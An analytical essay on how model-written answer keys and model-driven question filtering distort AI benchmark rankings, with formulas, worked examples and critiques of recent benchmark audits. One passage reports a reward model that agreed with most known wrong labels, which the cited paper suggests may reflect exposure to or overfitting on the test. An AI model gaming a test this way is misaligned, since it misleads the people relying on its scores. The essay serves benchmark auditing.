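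The checker's ability matters as much as the gold answers. On a set of AMC questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.1 percent with ordinary voting. A checker of the same size raised this to 57.1 percent, closing 12 percent of the gap to training on gold answers. A 4-billion-parameter checker raised it to 59.4 percent, closing 39 percent of the gap. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the larger model, which acts partly as a teacher.

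Gold answers can also go into training, like the occasional correct rewards that Egashira and colleagues used. But a builder should keep some gold questions out of training and test the model on them regularly. If agreement keeps rising while accuracy on those questions falls, the builder can stop training and return to an earlier version of the model.

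## When model answers become a test's answer key

A wrong answer in a test's key can change which model looks best. Most good models probably lose a point when a person made the mistake, but when a model made it, models that make the same mistake gain a point and models that answer correctly lose one. A score against a model-made key therefore measures agreement with the labelling model. Agreement is close to accuracy when the labelling model is nearly always right, but developers build new tests mainly for questions that models still get wrong.

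### How a better model gets a lower score

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a test's questions correctly, and the test's builder uses all its answers as the answer key. The model then scores 100 percent on the test.

Suppose the model that wrote the answer key is right on 90 percent of the questions, a better model is right on 95 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Both models are right on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 0.5 percent. The better model therefore scores between 85.5 and 86 percent against the key, depending on how often their wrong answers match.

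A weaker model answers only 85 percent of the questions correctly, but it repeats all of the labeller's mistakes. It matches the key on the 85 percent it gets right and the 10 percent the labeller gets wrong, so it scores 95 percent, and the most accurate of the three models ranks last.

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. On questions with a correct label, matching the key and being right are the same thing, so the whole difference comes from the wrong labels:

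score − accuracy = λ(m − r).

Here λ is the label error rate. Among the questions with a wrong label, m is the share on which the tested model gives the same wrong answer, and r is the share it answers correctly. For the better model, if the two models' wrong answers always match, the distortion is 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.95), or −9 points. For the weaker model, it is 0.1 × (1 − 0), or +10 points.

Since m − r lies between −1 and 1, a key can reverse the order of two models only if their true accuracies differ by less than 2λ. That limit is 20 points in this example, and would be 4 points if 2 percent of the labels were wrong. A perfect model would score 90 percent here, so a model can score higher only by repeating some of the labeller's mistakes.

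The example assumes that every question has one right answer, that the answer judge is reliable, and that the labeller gives the same answers in the test as in the key. The next table changes one condition at a time. It assumes that when two models are both wrong on a question, they give the same wrong answer.

| Condition | Labeller | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100% | 86% | 95% |
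| Weaker model's errors are unrelated to the labeller's | 100% | 86% | 78% |
| Better model errs only where the labeller does | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Key is a majority vote that the labeller's single attempts match 85% of the time | 85% | 86% | 95% |

When the models' errors are unrelated, the test ranks the better model above the weaker one but still puts the labeller first. If the weaker model gets none of the wrongly labelled questions right, it can overtake the better one by repeating just over 10 percent of the labeller's mistakes. If it instead answers those questions correctly whenever it doesn't repeat the mistake, it has to repeat more than 55 percent. In the multiple-choice comparisons by Kim and colleagues, wrong answers matched 42 to 60 percent of the time, so a reversal doesn't require unusually similar models.

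Questions without a valid answer, such as some of the converted proofs in OpenMathReasoning, are even worse test questions. No model can answer them correctly, so a model can score on them only by matching the stored answer.

### When models choose the questions

Models can also distort a test whose key is entirely correct, by determining which questions stay in it. In an invented example, a builder starts with 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. Models A, B and C each get 95 percent of the easy questions and 45 percent of the hard ones right, and their errors are unrelated within each group. When two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 10 percent of the time. Each model gives the same answers when tested as it gave while the builder was making the test.

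| How the builder made the test | Questions left | Share that are hard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key, all questions | 1,000 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Key consists of A's answers | 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| Correct key, keeps questions where A and B agree | 568 | 20% | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| Correct key, keeps questions that A fails | 300 | 92% | 0% | 49% | 49% |

Using model A's answers as the key doesn't change the questions, but it makes them appear harder for every other model. Keeping only questions on which models A and B agree makes the test easier for everyone, and it favours A and B because it removes most of their mistakes. Keeping only questions that A fails makes the test harder and puts A last.

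These selection effects depend on how consistently the models answer. If every new attempt had the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, A would also score 49 percent on the questions it had failed. Real models repeat many of their mistakes but not all, so they fall between this case and perfect consistency.

Selecting the questions that a model fails also raises the share of wrong labels, as difficulty filters do in training data. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong and A never matched them, about 15 percent of the labels in the final test would be wrong. No model could then score above 85 percent without repeating those mistakes.

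LiveAoPSBench selects questions by agreement, but in a milder way than the example. Mahdavi and colleagues had Llama and Qwen models rewrite forum answers, then dropped the questions on which the rewrites differed. This mainly removed posts that were unclear or hard to convert into a short answer. Such posts are probably more common on hard questions, so removing them would make the test easier. Any advantage for later Llama or Qwen models is likely to be small, because they have to solve the questions, while the rewriting models only had to copy answers from the posts.

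### Tests with model-made references

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, built a test called RECOM from questions posted on Reddit's AskReddit forum in September 2025. Llama-3.1-8B summarised the replies to each question, and the summary became the reference answer. The researchers compared these summaries with answers from four models, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, on 11,515 questions.

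Llama came first on BLEU-1, a measure of shared words, with 7.6 percent against 6.2 for Mistral-7B and 3.7 for GPT-OSS-20B. Mistral-7B came first on most other measures, usually by a small margin, with Llama second. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that the test may favour Llama but argue that this does not affect their results, because the overall pattern is the same for all four models. That argument is too weak, because the models could share a pattern even if Llama gained a point or two for writing like its own summaries. Mistral's lead shows only that any such advantage was too small to put Llama first on every measure.

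One of the researchers checked a tenth of the summaries. A second set of summaries by another model would have been more informative, because any change in Llama's rank would have shown how much it gained from writing the references. AskReddit questions tend to invite opinions and stories, so many have no correct answer for a summary to capture.

In mathematics and science, a model-made answer key can affect a study's main conclusion. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 8,598 sequences of questions that combine up to four subjects. For multiple-choice questions, three model votes decided the stored answer. For other questions, the researchers stored three model-written references and scored each tested model against the closest one. They also deleted questions on which the models' answers differed widely.

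Gong and colleagues argue that the labelling models do not define what the test measures, because its purpose is to track how scores fall as questions combine more subjects. Among large models, average recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, fell from 28.8 percent with one subject to 18.2 percent with four. But the labelling models probably also make more mistakes on questions that combine more subjects. If so, even a perfect model's score would fall as the number of subjects grew, and some of the reported decline would come from errors in the answer key.

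On single-subject questions, the much older Mixtral-8x7B had a recall of 56.4 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for GPT-5.2. Long answers raise recall, and the two models were almost level on F1, which penalises extra words, at 22.4 and 22.0 percent. Qwen3-Next-80B had an F1 score of 65.7 percent, which length cannot explain. It may have answered better, or it may be related to the models that wrote the references. The paper does not name those models, so readers cannot rule out the second explanation.

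Six doctoral students checked half of XDomainBench's 52,582 questions and found problems in 0.4 percent of them. Each student had about 4,400 questions on average, so they probably did not solve each one before looking at the stored answer. The low rate is therefore better evidence that the questions are clear than that the stored answers are correct.

Expert review can limit the effect of model votes. In *IDGen* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2024), Hunyuan, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen voted on the answers to mathematics questions, with ties broken at random, and mathematicians then revised the key. Human experts also scored the tested models. On the hardest data, GPT-4 Turbo came first of five models and Qwen fourth, so having voted on the key did not clearly help. The procedure for general questions was more circular, because Hunyuan scored answers from five models, including its own, and the answer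 it rated highest became the reference. If Hunyuan prefers its own style, the reference answers will be biased toward it. People could test for such a preference by choosing among the same five answers without knowing which model wrote each.

A model can also gain from errors in an answer key that it did not write. *Item response theory* uses one set of results to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, which can expose questions with an odd pattern of successes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied this method to 114 models on seven tests, and 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. One leading reward model agreed with 78 percent of the wrong labels that the method detected, compared with 38 percent for similar models. The paper suggests that this model may have seen the test data or been tuned too closely to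 the test.

By the formula above, those rates matter even if few labels are wrong. On a test with two options per question and 5 percent wrong labels, a model that matches 78 percent of the wrong labels would score 4 percentage points higher than an equally accurate model that matches 38 percent. This gap is the benefit of agreeing with the key's mistakes for any reason, so it does not measure how strongly models favour answers from their own family.

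### Errors that models find in human keys

Human-made keys also contain many mistakes, and models are good at finding them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, had several models answer questions from fifteen older tests. People then inspected every question that at least one model had apparently got wrong and decided whether to keep it, correct its answer or remove it. They removed 76 of 1,312 questions from six mathematics tests as badly written and corrected the answers to seven others. A majority vote could have corrected those seven answers, but it would have left the 76 bad questions in the tests with new answers.

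Vendrow and colleagues note that their counts are lower bounds, because nobody inspected a question if all the models agreed with its key. This method misses few errors when people wrote the key and the models rarely repeat those people's mistakes. But if a model produced the key, the method misses any error which that model shares with all the models used for checking.

Harder tests contain more errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest revision of Humanity's Last Exam, kept 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Outside experts first judged each question and answer, and models attempted each question eight times as a further check. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the project's own experts made the final decision.

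Models considerably influenced those decisions. The published prompts instruct one model to repair a question after reading earlier model answers, and another to choose among the proposed repairs. Under the rules, agreement between models is not proof and experts make the final decision, but the experts could see the models' answers.

On questions with a revised statement or answer, the seven models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. This increase alone does not validate the revisions, because moving an answer key towards answers that models already give will raise their scores whether or not the new answers are right. Some revisions are easy to verify. For example, one question asks how many independent solutions a certain geometric condition has in n dimensions, and the corrected answer, n(n + 1)/2, follows from a standard result.

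In other cases, the answer depends on how one reads the question. One question asks for the expected acceptance rate in speculative decoding, where a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it, when both are the same model. The original answer was below 1, because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is correct in theory. Most models would probably give the theoretical answer, but the original author's point about real hardware was defensible.

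On the full test, the revision changed the ranking only by breaking a tie for fourth place. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4 to 48.2 percent. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Many members of the team work on Alibaba's Qwen models, but there is no sign that the revision favoured the Qwen model tested. It gained 8.2 points, while gains across all the models ranged from 7.8 to 11.5.

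In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that flawed tests had made models look much worse than they were. Physics faculty and graduate researchers examined 308 apparent model errors in six tests. They attributed 194 to the tests' questions or reference answers, 95 to the program or model that graded the responses, and only 19 to the tested model. The table gives average accuracy before and after correction on three of the tests.

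| Test | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |

GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last to first on PHYBench, but its final lead over Gemini is only 0.3 points on 87 questions. Most of this rise came from changes in grading. The original grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key contained the equal expression √6P/18, and 40 of the 56 PHYBench cases the experts examined were grading errors.

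CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, shows the answer key's effect more clearly because Ansari and colleagues used the same grading method before and after their repairs and kept 49 of the 50 questions. They repaired 29 of them. Scores rose by 26 to 32 points for the three models in the table. Kimi K3, an open model, dropped from first place to third, although it had led GPT-5.6-Sol by only half a point.

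GPT-5.6-Sol may have had an advantage on the other two tests in the table because of how the experts chose which questions to examine. To save time, they looked only at questions that this model had failed in every attempt. They deleted 86 flawed questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, but a flawed question would have stayed in the test if GPT-5.6-Sol had matched its answer at least once.

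The published scores are consistent with a small effect of this kind. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the number of correct answers before and after the deletions. GPT-5.6-Sol's total fell by about 4 percent, while the other five models' totals fell by 8 to 11 percent. Grading differences could explain some of this difference, but an audit based on one model's failures should produce the same pattern.

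GPT-5.6-Sol had a reported score of 32.3 percent on 70 challenges from a test called CritPt. The official answers are not public, so the experts derived their own for 56 of the challenges. With this new key and different grading, the model scored 82.6 percent on the original questions. The omitted challenges explain little of the gap, because even if all the model's official successes had been among the 56, its official score on them would have been about 40 percent. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but without the official key, they cannot separate grading errors from differences between the two sets of answers.

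The same audit includes a case in which settling such disputes by a majority vote of model answers would have produced a wrong reference answer. The question asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams, which is 192. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals and got 35/384.

### Models that look for errors

Models can help audit a test without deciding the audit's outcome. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, which has a model compare a test's instructions, reference solution and grading code. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, Claude Opus 4.6 found 83.3 percent of the known defects, and 91.7 percent when it could see how another model had attempted the tasks. On a second test, seeing such attempts had mixed effects. BenchGuard by default classifies a defect as an error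 in the instructions if it could belong to either the instructions or the reference answer, so its counts may understate the errors in reference answers.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used models to check a medical test whose labels other models had helped produce. The models flagged suspicious labels, and physicians agreed that there was an error in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage. This is encouraging, but the result is compatible with a true error rate among flagged labels as low as 65 percent, and it doesn't measure how many errors the models missed. Where a patient's record lacks the information for a calculation, the paper recommends changing the answer to "not available" instead of deleting the question. Forum questions with missing conditions could get a similar label, so that models receive credit for noticing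 the problem.

A model that did not help build a test can check its answers more independently. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes such a check on a test of how well models understand people from long records of conversations. A separate model graded all 1,533 entries, using instructions the builders had written before looking at any entries. The builders then compared its findings with the conversations by hand. They replaced 19 reference answers, removed unsupported parts from another 129 and withdrew 67 entries. They also re-examined 108 answers and left them unchanged, so accepting every finding automatically would probably have damaged the key. The first version of the instructions contained two mistakes, and the builders had to repeat the check.

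### Checks from outside the models

As with forum labels, the most direct check is to have an expert solve each question before seeing any proposed answer. Neither of the two large science audits did this. Ansari and colleagues showed their reviewers the model's responses, and Zhai and colleagues showed theirs evidence from repeated model attempts. An expert who reads a fluent solution first may overlook the same condition that the model did.

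Blind checking a 500-question test would take two experts a combined 1,000 hours at an hour per question. Suitable experts can also be hard to find, which is why Ansari and colleagues covered only 56 of the 70 CritPt challenges. A builder can reduce the hours by having experts solve a random sample blind and then review the remaining disputes while seeing the models' answers. The blind sample would show how often the reviewers were too easily persuaded.

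Checking an answer by running a program takes much less work, when the question allows it. A few lines of code can list all 36 rolls of two dice, and a computer algebra system can substitute proposed roots into an equation. The check is independent only if its author worked from the question and did not reuse the code or reasoning behind the stored answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), which audits tests of whether models can apply written rules, traces errors shared by the process that generated reference answers and the process that replayed them. When both processes make the same mistake, their answers match and the check misses it. The paper also cites an audit of database queries in which correcting the questions and reference queries changed the ranking of methods.

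A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee than a calculation. A proof checker verifies every step from the stated assumptions to the answer, so it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. If the forum question leaves out a condition about rotations, a valid proof that the answer is 720 can still answer a different question from the one intended. Translating thousands of forum questions into formal language also takes a lot of work, and ambiguous questions have no single correct translation.

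Where a builder cannot check the whole key, a smaller set of gold answers can correct the scores. The gold questions have to be a random sample of the test. Let G be a model's accuracy on the gold questions, K its score on those same questions against the model-made key, and S its score against the model-made key on the full test. An estimate of its true accuracy is

G + w(S − K),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is 0, the estimate uses only the gold questions. If w is 1, it takes the full-test score and adds the average error found on the gold questions. The best weight depends on how closely the two keys agree.

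The table gives the 95 percent margins of error with 200 gold questions and a very large test. It assumes, as in the first example, that the labeller is right 90 percent of the time and that the tested model's errors are unrelated to the labeller's.

| Tested model's accuracy | Gold questions only | w = 1 | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±6.8 points | ±4.4 points | ±4.1 points |
| 95% | ±3.0 points | ±4.2 points | ±2.6 points |

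For the model with 60 percent accuracy, adding the model-made key at the best weight makes 200 gold questions as informative as about 540 would be on their own. For the model with 95 percent accuracy, the equivalent is only about 270, and giving the model-made key full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring it, because the labeller makes more mistakes than this model does. Model-made keys are therefore least useful for measuring the strongest models.

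The 200 gold questions would also be enough to expose the false ranking in the first example. The better model would lead by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. Contest problems with official answers would be cheaper to use than new expert solutions, but they would give a reliable correction only for a test of similar problems.
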